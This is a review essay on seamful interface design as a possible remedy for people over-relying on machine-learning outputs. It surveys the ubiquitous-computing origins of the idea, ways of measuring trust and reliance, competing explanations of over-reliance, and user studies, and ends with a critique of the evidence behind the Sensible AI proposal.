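# Seamful design in machine-learning interfaces as a remedy for over-reliance on model outputs

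## What is a seamful interface, and what counts as over-reliance?

In seamful design, designers deliberately show users some of a system's gaps, limits and inner workings. Seamless design hides them so that the system takes little effort or thought to use. The idea comes from research on mobile and wireless computing in the 1990s and early 2000s. Researchers have since proposed it for machine-learning systems, hoping that people who can see where a model is weak will be less ready to accept its mistakes.

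In seamful design, a seam is any gap, limit or mismatch in a system. The usual illustration is patchy wireless coverage. A laptop with a seamless interface connects on its own and gives no sign of the state of the network until the connection drops in some corner of the building. A seamful interface might show a map of signal strength across the building. The user can then decide where to sit, or when to send a file before walking on, even though the network itself is no better. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, call such a map a classic example, since a person who knows where the Wi-Fi is weakest can make the best use of it. Hengesbach (2022), in *Undoing Seamlessness*, describes an early version by the computer scientist Matthew Chalmers, with coloured tiles for good and bad signal over an aerial photograph.

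### Seams in ubiquitous computing

The word "seamful" goes back to Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, an early advocate of ubiquitous computing, in which many small computers spread around a person's surroundings replace the one on the desk. Weiser wanted these computers to be invisible in the way a good pencil is to someone concentrating on their writing. But in *Building Invisible Interfaces*, the slides for a talk he gave in November 1994, Weiser (1994) listed "seamless" as a misleading concept. He argued that it is easy to make everything the same and hard to let each thing be itself alongside other things. His stated goal was "seamful systems, with beautiful seams".

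Weiser illustrated this around the laboratory with the example of combining a paint program with a text editor. According to Chalmers and MacColl's *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, he complained that seamless integration forced the user to work in only one of the two or to patch the pieces together crudely. He imagined a user who could brush some letters in the paint program, run the editor's search-and-replace on them, and then wash colour over the result. Each tool would keep its own character, and the user would benefit from the connection between them.

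In the 1994 slides, Weiser also presented "how much to hide from the user" as a research problem, one that seamful design still faces. Wireless bandwidth rises and falls as a person moves about. Applications could display the current bandwidth, a separate control panel could do so, or users could work it out from how slowly things ran. For battery power, he suggested colouring every button according to the energy that pressing it would use. He was also suspicious of "a computer idealized as an assistant", partly because he thought the ideal led people to misplace their trust.

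Companies and funding bodies turned Weiser's idea of invisibility into a demand for seamlessness. Chalmers and Ian MacColl, both at the University of Glasgow, questioned that demand in 2003. They pointed out that sensors have limited resolution, connections fail, and no budget is large enough to remove every such limit. Designers can spend money hiding the limits, or they can let users make use of some of them. A mobile phone does both. It shows signal strength as a row of bars, so a caller can move to get a better signal, but it hides the handover from one radio cell to the next because callers seldom want to know about it.

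The Glasgow group had learned some of this from its own mistake. It built a system that let three people share a tour of the Mackintosh Interpretation Centre, an exhibition in Glasgow, though only one of them was in the room. That visitor carried a handheld computer, another moved a figure through a three-dimensional model of the room, and the third clicked on a map on a web page. All three could talk to one another and see one another's positions. The two remote visitors' positions were exact because software set them. An ultrasonic system located the visitor in the room much less accurately, with half of its readings off by more than 0.52 metres and one in twenty by more than 1.83 metres. The display still drew all three as equally precise points.

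As a result, the visitor in the room seemed to jump by up to two metres, and the others sometimes struggled to work out what they were all looking at. One visitor compensated by running his figure back and forth so that the others would see it move on their small maps. Groups looking at a long wall of dated panels repeated the year aloud far more than ordinary museum visitors would, because the positions were too coarse to point with. Chalmers and MacColl judged that they had been "excessively seamless", and that a patch showing where the visitor might be could have served people better than a point. This was a suggestion for a later design, so the trial is evidence only of the problem.

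They took a list of four ways to present uncertain information from their colleague Steve Benford. A pessimistic display shows only what is certain to be correct. An optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct, as the museum system did. A cautious display presents the uncertainty openly, and an opportunistic one makes use of it.

People can also exploit a seam that no designer meant them to use. In November and December 2001, a related project staged a chase game in Sheffield. Three performers ran through the streets with satellite positioning receivers, trying to catch members of the public who were moving figures on an online map of the same streets. The estimated positioning error averaged 12.4 metres and reached 106 metres, with the worst readings in narrow built-up streets. The runners struggled on the first day, but by the second they had learned which open spaces had good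 reception and waited for players to enter them. Chalmers and MacColl write that this significantly changed the balance of the game. The runners were also more practised by then, and they had learned where reception was good through hours of running, without a display to show them. The game is therefore good evidence that people can use knowledge of a system's limits, but weaker evidence that a designer can give them that knowledge on a screen.

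### Choosing what to reveal

None of these researchers wanted interfaces to reveal every seam. In *Seamful ubiquity*, a short workshop paper that preceded the 2003 paper, MacColl, Chalmers and colleagues described seamlessness as one end of a continuum and said designers had barely explored the other end. Chalmers and MacColl added that letting users adapt a system to their own purposes may be a bad choice when consistent behaviour is needed for legal, medical or educational reasons.

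Inman and Ribes (2019) reviewed this literature in *Beautiful Seams*, and later writers tend to quote their definitions. In their wording, which Hengesbach reproduces, seamless design emphasises "clarity, simplicity, ease of use, and consistency", while seamful design emphasises "configurability, user appropriation, and revelation of complexity, ambiguity, or inconsistency". Appropriation here means using a system in ways its designers did not plan.

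Inman and Ribes rejected the idea that the two definitions are opposites. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *PatchLens*, no system reveals everything, so concealing something is as much a design decision as revealing it. The Wi-Fi map, for example, shows signal strength but leaves out radio channels, network addresses and many other details that wouldn't help someone looking for a seat. Ehsan and colleagues also draw on Inman and Ribes for the point that designers must decide which seams to reveal, how and when. For AI models, they define a seam as a mismatch between what the designers assumed and the conditions of use, and they also ask who should see it.

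In 2004, Chalmers and Areti Galani offered a rule for choosing which seams to expose, which Lincroft and colleagues restate: users should be able to reveal a seam when their task is to understand or change the mechanism beneath it, and what they then see should be robust, simple and easy to manipulate. This rule is hard to meet, and it also means that an experiment comparing "a seamful interface" with "a seamless one" can settle little, because the result will depend on which seam the designers revealed and what users could do about it.

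In *Ethics of Seamless infrastructures*, Ratto (2007) took up the ethical worry that invisible computing could make its users passive. Passivity is harder to observe than a lost connection. People using a Wi-Fi map find out whether they have a signal, but people using a model that recommends answers have to accept the good ones and reject the bad ones, often without learning afterwards which were which.

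### Trust and reliance

Automation researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is how far a person believes that the model will serve them well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. A person relies on the model when they follow its output. Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

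Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgment, is one possible cause of over-reliance. A person may also follow a wrong output because they are in a hurry or because nothing about the case revealed the error. Following the model may be sensible when nothing reveals the error, but it still counts as over-reliance because researchers score the behaviour against the right answer, not against what the person could have known.

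Measuring reliance is less simple than counting how often people agree with a model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement may only mean that the person and the model would have reached the same answer separately. Many experiments therefore borrow a set-up from research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. If the judge commits to an answer before seeing the advice, researchers can observe the change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of this kind. The switch fraction is how often people drop their initial answer for the model's. The weight of advice applies to numerical estimates:

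weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees the model's 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means they ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its number. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was good, so researchers have to look at wrong and right advice separately to find over-reliance and under-reliance.

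A trust questionnaire cannot replace these measures of behaviour. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's ratings of their advisors mostly tracked how much they relied on them, but where the two differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the advisor's quality. Participants who received no feedback did not adjust their reliance to the advisor's quality at all, yet the ratings of those who conversed with the advisor, rather than receiving bare hints, still partly reflected it. Those who conversed had apparently noticed something but did not act on it. An interface could likewise make people more doubtful about a model while they go on accepting its answers.

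The gap between trust and reliance can be wider still. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI answers because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on AI heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. According to the study, trust depended on how knowledgeable a source seemed, while reliance depended more on how socially easy the source was to consult. The evidence comes from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so it is better suited to suggesting why trust and reliance diverge than to estimating how often they do.

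The kind of trust the questionnaire measures also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds and compared people's decisions before and after a conversation with an AI system. Only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04), and the position people held before the conversation was a much stronger predictor (0.48). *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measurement scales, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot show good judgment. Good judgment requires people to adjust their trust to evidence about the system's performance and to act in ways that fit the risk of the task.

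### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and either follows it or gives a different one.

| | User follows the model | User rejects the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 (all correct) | 4 (all wrong) | 80 |
| Model wrong | 14 (all wrong) | 6 (4 correct, 2 wrong) | 20 |

Over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The user corrected four of the model's errors but got four cases wrong that the model had right, so together they get 76 + 4 = 80 cases right, the same as the model alone. Someone who accepted every model output would also score 80, with over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of zero, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

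The same arithmetic works for other numbers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *u* the rate of under-reliance, *o* the rate of over-reliance, and *r* the share of rejected wrong answers that the user manages to replace with the right one. Then:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*r*

If a change to the interface halved over-reliance, from 70% to 35%, and affected nothing else, joint accuracy would rise from 80% to nearly 85%. But an interface that makes people more suspicious of wrong answers may also make them more suspicious of right ones, which are four times as common in this example. If the user rejected nine of the 80 right answers instead of four, under-reliance would still be only about 11%, but joint accuracy would fall back to about 80%.

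The calculation also assumes that *r* stays at two-thirds, which is probably too high. The six wrong answers that the user rejected at first were presumably the easiest to recognise as wrong. A user who spots a less obvious error may still have no better answer to give.

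## Why would an effortless interface lead people to accept a model's mistakes?

Researchers explain over-reliance on easy-to-use systems in two main ways. The first is that a smooth interface keeps people thinking quickly and automatically, so they never look for the error. Designers who accept this explanation will try to slow people down. The second is that people roughly weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and often skip the check for sensible reasons. This view leads designers to try to make errors quicker to find.

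### Fast thinking

The first explanation comes from dual-process theory in psychology. In the version Daniel Kahneman popularized, System 1 is quick, automatic thinking that relies on rules of thumb, and System 2 is slow, effortful reasoning. People mostly use System 1 and turn to System 2 when something surprises them or looks difficult. An interface that removes surprises and difficulties therefore removes the usual reasons to stop and think.

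*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles and treats seamless design as one of four themes. It concludes that designs without friction, such as autoplay and infinite scrolling, tend to encourage System 1 behaviour, which is fast and intuitive. But most of its evidence on this theme concerns social media and video feeds, where the harm is that people watch things they would rather not have watched. Accepting a false answer is a different kind of mistake, and only two of the 27 articles dealt with decision support systems. The review's search terms also included "dark pattern", and it set aside the benefits of smooth design, so it is more useful for suggesting how the harm might happen than for estimating how often it does.

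Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, artificial cognition outside the brain, to the dual-process theory of intuition and deliberation. They predict "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI output with minimal scrutiny and overrides both. This differs from the simpler two-system account because people who surrender aren't following their own intuitions either. Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

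Critics doubt that thinking divides neatly into two systems. The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the supposed features of automatic thinking, such as being effortless, unconscious and unintentional, often don't occur together. A skilled typist, for instance, types with little effort but does so intentionally and can stop at will. A researcher studying over-reliance could therefore attribute someone's quick acceptance of an answer to automatic thinking (System 1) when the person had deliberately decided that the answer wasn't worth checking.

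### The cost of checking

The second account begins with that decision. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, connect it to research on information foraging, in which people weigh the search for evidence against the time and effort it takes. A simple version of the calculation has four parts. Let *q* be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find and correct the error, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when:

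*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The model in the earlier worked example is wrong 20% of the time. If a five-minute check would catch half of its errors, checking saves time on average only when a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes (5 divided by 0.2 × 0.5). If the model improves and is wrong only 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 200 minutes. Someone planning a dinner could reasonably accept every answer, and would then have an over-reliance score of 100%.

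A seamless interface can still be at fault, because hiding the sources behind an answer can make it harder to check. The interface can also hide signs that the model handles a particular case badly, so that the user underestimates *q*, the chance that the answer is wrong. People may then be making a reasonable choice with bad information.

The two accounts predict different results from some changes to an interface:

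| Change | If fast thinking causes over-reliance | If the cost of checking causes it |
|---|---|---|
| A pause before the user can accept an answer | Falls, if the pause prompts reasoning | Changes little, unless the user spends the wait checking |
| A quicker way to verify the answer | Changes little if the user never thinks of verifying | Falls |
| A larger penalty for mistakes | Falls only if the penalty prompts reasoning | Falls |

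Experiments have tested both forcing users to pause and making outputs easier to check. The two accounts are hard to separate in practice, because dual-process theorists also think people avoid System 2 partly to save effort. Hard tasks and short deadlines should increase over-reliance under either account.

### Anchoring, fluency and plausibility

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen may begin by asking whether the patient fits pneumonia, and give other illnesses less thought. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, point out that a chatbot usually gives a single, authoritative answer, which can anchor even cautious users. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, propose that an explanation does harm if people see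 it before they can reflect on the model and its prediction.

People tend to treat fluent, detailed text as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This is a fair guess about human writers, because a good explanation usually takes knowledge, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants ended up agreeing with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisors in 65%. The model's messages were about four times as long. They also contained mathematics more often (in 59% of conversations, against 13%), so the experiment can't separate the effect of good prose from that of better arguments.

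An answer can also sound as if evidence supports it. In the real chatbot conversations that Biswas and Lin collected, 31.9% of the answers that users replied to invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals to authority were false alarms, which would lower the ratio of appeals to web addresses from 24:1 to about 16:1. Some platforms' records may also be missing links that users could see.

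The last mechanism, proposed by Kaur and colleagues, is that someone who has a plausible explanation for a model's prediction won't be inclined to look for the accurate one. They derived this claim from the work of the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people need to understand only enough to get on with their projects. But Kaur had already led a study in which people did something very similar.

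### Data scientists who misread their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who might seem least likely to trust a model without checking it. Each participant used one of two tools that show how a model works. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a chart can show each contribution on its own. SHAP explains a model too complicated to read directly by assigning each input a share of the credit for each prediction.

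The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they had faced at work. They then built those problems into a 1994 US census dataset, from which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to the average, 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38.

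The researchers watched eleven data scientists explore the data and counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Even so, participants found an average of only 2.5 of the six problems. Four caught the problem with the ages. Another saw the effect of age 38 on the chart and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

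One participant did check the chart by running several tests on the data. They found that a comparison of averages agreed with the chart about age, and declared "All's good!" The tests took time and effort, but they used the same altered data as the chart, so they could only confirm the mistake.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. They randomly assigned each person one of the tools, with either accurate charts or charts whose input names were rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated its readiness for use just as highly. Only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low readiness rating. For each of the three types of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately say what the scores meant. More experienced people tended to give lower readiness ratings.

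The study can't show whether attractive charts made people less critical, because everyone in it had charts. People with the GAM charts read them more accurately and reported less mental effort than people with SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong. The tools also explained different models, which weakens the comparison. One participant said the charts were made for fast thinking, though "every detail about them requires that I think slow". The problem may have been that the charts looked easier to read than they were.

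### What heavy over-reliers do

Liu and colleagues tried to distinguish the different ways people over-rely on a chatbot by recording what they did on the screen. The 77 participants, recruited at two universities, used GPT-4 for three tasks. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the model's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and instructed the model to maintain them if anyone objected. They then used software to group similar stretches of clicking, scrolling, typing and pasting, and examined which groups were associated with high or low over-reliance.

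| Task | Heavier over-reliance | Lighter over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Summary | Rapid scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Careful reading at the start, then small edits at particular places |
| Survival ranking | A look at the model's answer for each item, with three or four switches of window in ten seconds | One look at the model's answer, then a series of rankings without it |

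Several of the participants who over-relied less on the model said they had a rough outline in mind before they used it. Having an outline would protect them from anchoring, but people who know more about a subject are also more likely to have one.

Liu and colleagues interpret the heavy copying as System 1 thinking, but the time and effort needed for checking explain it equally well. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers had made the tasks hard enough that people would need the model to finish. They had also warned participants that not using it might reduce their pay. Nothing important depended on the Copenhagen trip. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may have produced some of the behaviour.

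Another pattern is harder to explain as fast thinking. Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote questions to the model. One question in this group was "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to a model that recommends matches. Yet the pattern appeared only among people who over-relied heavily on the model. One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with the model and "it convinced me". These people had slowed down and noticed that something might be wrong, but they took their doubts to the same model that had made the error.

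These findings are all correlations from a small sample. In the ranking task, the over-reliance score compared people with one another, so it doesn't measure what share of the errors a typical person accepted.

### An assistant that is always wrong

If people skip checks because they expect a model to be right, they should rely on it less once they learn it is usually wrong. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the assistant was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

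In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. In the last round, 95% adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Those last-round questions were the ones participants had felt least sure about, so it may have been easy to change their minds. The third experiment, with 420 people, used the question that each participant had most confidently answered correctly, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Anyone it persuaded was therefore over-relying. This table gives the share of people who adopted the wrong answer after a conversation:

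| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Anchoring on the model's answer can't explain these results, because participants had committed to their own answers first.

The effect of feedback fits the cost account fairly well, because people relied less on the bad assistant when they could see that it was bad. The 61% in the first experiment fits less well. Participants had seen four errors in a row, yet most still followed the fifth piece of advice. With only two possible answers, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. But participants earned nothing extra for being correct, so they had little reason to work this out.

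Across the first three experiments, people who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, were somewhat harder to persuade (by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation). People who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to persuade. The need-for-cognition result doesn't favour either account. A dual-process theorist could say that people with higher scores used System 2 more, but effortful thinking is also less of a burden for people who enjoy it.

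### How often people question an answer

Biswas and Lin studied how people respond to answers in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, none later than October 2025. In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those replies and continued without visible objection in the other 71.3%.

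The 71.3% is not a rate of over-reliance, because many of the answers were presumably correct and some users may have looked them up elsewhere before replying. The figure also depends on how a language model classified the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels for replies it had marked as checks or challenges, but nobody measured how many checks or challenges the model had missed.

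Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group more often (14.0%) than those about writing (5.2%). The effort of checking could explain the difference, since someone who runs faulty code soon finds out, while uncovering a false claim in an essay takes a separate search. But conversations in which people were looking for information fell into the group nearly as often as technical ones (12.4%), although their claims can seldom be tested as quickly.

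### Did any of these studies vary seamlessness?

None of these studies compared how many of the same model's mistakes people accepted with a seamless interface and with a seamful one. Liu and colleagues used one interface throughout. Biswas and Lin had several platforms in their data, but the models and users also differed between platforms.

The third experiment on the unreliable assistant came closest to testing whether ease alone causes over-reliance. Some participants had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a single line stating that a certain answer was correct. Reading one line takes less effort than an exchange of messages, so if ease alone caused over-reliance, the hint should have been more persuasive. But only 17% of people adopted the wrong answer after a hint, compared with 42% after a conversation. However, the conversation also supplied arguments, which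 may have influenced people.

Conversation made people more willing to accept wrong answers, but it also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier rounds without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%.

The evidence therefore shows that people accept many errors from systems with smooth interfaces, but not that the smoothness causes this. They might accept nearly as many from a clumsier system with equally good arguments. Feedback reduced reliance on the bad assistant without making the conversation less smooth. In a sense it revealed a seam, because it showed people where the assistant had failed. But the researchers could provide this feedback only because they already knew the answers, which the designer of a real system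 usually doesn't know.

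## What does the proposal for machine-learning interfaces say, and does its argument hold?

Seamful design came to machine learning through research on explanations. Two papers from 2021 called for seams in the charts and numbers that explain a model's outputs. In 2022, Kaur and colleagues made a fuller argument in *Sensible AI*, which also covers the rest of the interface. All three papers respond to evidence that people accept explanations too readily, but none tested a seamful interface.

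### Early calls for seamful explanations

Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, criticised charts that score each of a model's inputs by its importance. They drew on feminist epistemology, which holds that people always know things from some social position and distrusts claims to a single neutral view. SHAP, one of the tools that the data scientists in the previous section misread, produces charts of this kind. Its scores have to add up to the model's prediction:

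prediction = baseline + score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ

But inputs often matter in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 (fraud) only when a payment is both large and sent abroad, and 0 otherwise. With a small domestic payment as the baseline, the method splits the credit evenly, giving each input a score of 0.5. Someone reading the chart might think that making the payment small would halve the output, when it would reduce the output to 0.

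Hancox-Li and Kumar also blamed ease of use. Data scientists can produce these charts quickly without knowing how the method works, which encourages them to trust results they don't understand. Hancox-Li and Kumar argued that designers should block a chart's most obvious reading when that reading is misleading, play down the chart's authority, and leave room for more than one interpretation. For instance, designers could draw the scores of strongly correlated inputs as less certain, or put several explanations of the same model side by side. A more extreme example is an artwork that uses the changing shape of a plant to show how much email of each type someone receives.

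An unfamiliar display may impress people as well as make them think. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for trapped explorers. The robots behaved identically, but two described their actions in ordinary language, while the third displayed only numerical estimates of how good each possible action was. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to.

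People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to find a use for them later. People without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. Exposing part of the robot's workings therefore raised trust without improving understanding. But participants only watched and gave their impressions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have relied on the robot.

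Ehsan and Riedl proposed "seamful explanations", which would show only the details that help people understand the system. For example, they suggested asking people what-if questions about the numbers.

### Sensemaking

*Sensible AI* begins with a doctor whose software predicts a diagnosis and shows which symptoms most influenced the prediction. The doctor can also change the symptoms and see the new prediction. Kaur and colleagues argue that this explanation is not enough. It leaves out that the model had little training data on patients like this one, and that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. The doctor's interpretation may also depend on whether they recently diagnosed someone with similar symptoms.

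Kaur and colleagues organise these influences with Karl Weick's theory of sensemaking, which describes how people interpret events, especially surprising ones. When something doesn't match their expectations, they look for a framework in which it makes sense. Weick listed seven properties of this process, which *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) also uses to study how people at work interpret the limits of AI. Kaur and colleagues turned each property into a claim about explanations:

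| Property | Claim about explanations |
|---|---|
| Identity | People adopt the explanation that reflects well on them |
| Social context | The same explanation works better in some social settings than in others |
| Retrospection | An explanation does harm if people see it before they have reflected |
| Enactment: people help create the situations they interpret | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand |
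| Ongoing activity | The emotion caused by an interruption changes what people understand |
| Extracted cues | People's understanding depends on which parts of an explanation stand out |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People who have a plausible explanation don't look for the accurate one |

Kaur and colleagues illustrate each claim with a short scenario. In one, a radiologist uses software that predicts COVID-19 from chest X-rays and highlights the areas that influenced the prediction. Some of these areas are in the lungs, but others are near the edge of the image and reflect how the X-ray was taken. Earlier researchers had found this flaw in real models. In the scenario, the radiologist explains away the odd areas by supposing that the patient coughed. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios like this don't show that sensemaking causes such mistakes.

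### High-reliability organisations

Weick and his colleagues also studied high-reliability organisations, which avoid catastrophes even though their work is dangerous. Examples include aircraft carriers, air traffic control systems and nuclear power plants. The researchers identified five principles that these organisations share, and Kaur and colleagues used them as inspiration for four design ideas. This table shows which principles they connect with seamful design and which with a companion idea, inducing scepticism:

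| Principle | What people in the organisation do | Seamful design | Inducing scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Look out for even the smallest failures | No | Yes |
| Reluctance to simplify | Treat each failure as unique and distrust familiar labels | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of the state of their systems | Yes | No |
| Commitment to resilience | Train for emergencies and keep things working when something fails | Yes | Yes |
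| Deference to expertise | Listen to the people closest to the work, who are often junior | No | No |

### The argument for seamful design

The argument itself takes up one paragraph. Kaur and colleagues start from the claim that effortless design encourages fast, automatic thinking, and they propose three remedies:

- **Showing complex details** of the model's outputs and processes should make users more reluctant to simplify.
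- **Reconfigurability**, together with training, should reduce superficial judgments. Users who change an input and see the output change should also become more sensitive to the model's operations.
- **Informational interruptions**, which greater user control makes possible, should support resilience by giving people new information before they carry on.

In the proposal's example, a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis receives a prompt to view cases with similar inputs but different diagnoses. Suppose the model predicts pneumonia for a patient with a fever, a cough and chest pain. The prompt brings up an earlier patient with almost the same inputs who had a blood clot in the lung. The doctor now knows that the symptoms fit both illnesses and can order a scan to tell them apart. This prompt interrupts the doctor and reveals complexity, but it doesn't let them reconfigure the model.

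The effect would depend on choices the paper leaves open. If the "different diagnoses" are other predictions by the same model, they show how little the inputs would have to change for the model to give a different answer. If they are confirmed diagnoses, they show that the inputs can't reliably separate the two illnesses.

The selection of cases could also mislead the doctor. Suppose that 90 of 100 earlier patients with these inputs had pneumonia and 10 had a clot. A prediction of pneumonia would be right 90% of the time, yet the prompt would show only the clot cases. Unless the display also gave the 90-to-10 split, the doctor might go from over-relying on the model to under-relying on it, and reject correct predictions.

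Another suggestion in *Sensible AI* could increase over-reliance. The system would ask for a further explanation whenever someone disregarded a predicted diagnosis, so developers could use the answer in later tests. Rejecting a prediction would then take more work than accepting it. If people over-rely on models partly to save effort, a busy doctor might accept more wrong predictions.

### Inducing scepticism

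Seamful design gives users information about the model and some control over it, while inducing scepticism encourages them to ask questions. The system might prompt users to ask how one prediction differs from others, or whether an importance score makes sense. It could also list the least important inputs instead of the most important. Another suggestion is to highlight cases in which the model is unsure, which overlaps with seamful design because these cases are also seams.

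General doubt can make people rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones. The similar cases in the seamful example at least give the doctor something specific to investigate.

Kaur and colleagues also propose mixed teams, in which novices' questions would prompt experts to look at an output more closely. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found some support for the idea that novices and experts notice different things. They watched 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists explore a dataset with SHAP. The novices tended to let the charts guide them, which risked over-reliance. The experts used the charts selectively to examine their own hypotheses but were more rigid. The novices then answered 81% of ten questions correctly and the experts 74%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Everyone worked alone, so the study can't show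 whether novices and experts would correct each other.

### The evidence that ease causes over-reliance

*Sensible AI* reports no experiment. It cites three earlier studies for its claim that effortless design leads to automatic reasoning. One is Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists, in which every participant had charts. Another, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. Both studies show that people over-rely on models despite explanations, but neither compared a seamless interface with a seamful one.

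Bansal's result is a little awkward for the proposal, because an explanation reveals more about a model than a bare answer does. Kaur and colleagues could reply that most explanations are seamless, since they reduce a complicated model to a neat bar chart. This may be true, but researchers would need to decide before seeing the results which explanations count as seamful. Otherwise, whenever an explanation failed to reduce over-reliance, they could call it seamless, and no experiment could count against the proposal.

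In the remaining study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) did vary how much effort the interface demanded, and they found that cognitive forcing functions could reduce over-reliance. This result supports interrupting people, but it doesn't show that complex details or reconfigurability would help.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares three authors with *Sensible AI*, tested more directly whether ready-made explanations make people careless. In the study, 119 machine-learning practitioners answered five questions about a dataset and a model. Those with explanation tools were correct 41–44% of the time, depending on the tool. Those who had to produce their own charts and statistics, with some hints, were correct 59% of the time and spent about 20 minutes on the questions, compared with three to five minutes for the others. The more accurate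 group started with less information about the model, so the benefit probably came from working things out for themselves.

Some over-reliance may also have little to do with ease of use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that over-reliance can come from user error or from attempts to avoid responsibility. A doctor who follows the model so they can blame it later may still follow it after seeing more detail.

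The claim that reconfigurability and training reduce superficial judgments has no citation. It also combines two changes, so even if people improved, researchers would have to test each separately to know which had helped. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim, because people with interactive what-if tools were no more accurate than people with static charts.

### From trained teams to a single user

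People in high-reliability organisations train together and review their failures, whereas someone using a model alone usually has no colleagues to notice a mistake and may never find out that they made one. Reluctance to simplify is a habit, and *Sensible AI* doesn't explain how showing complicated details on a screen would create it. The connection between interruptions and resilience is even weaker, because a prompt to look at another patient is very different from practising for an emergency with a team.

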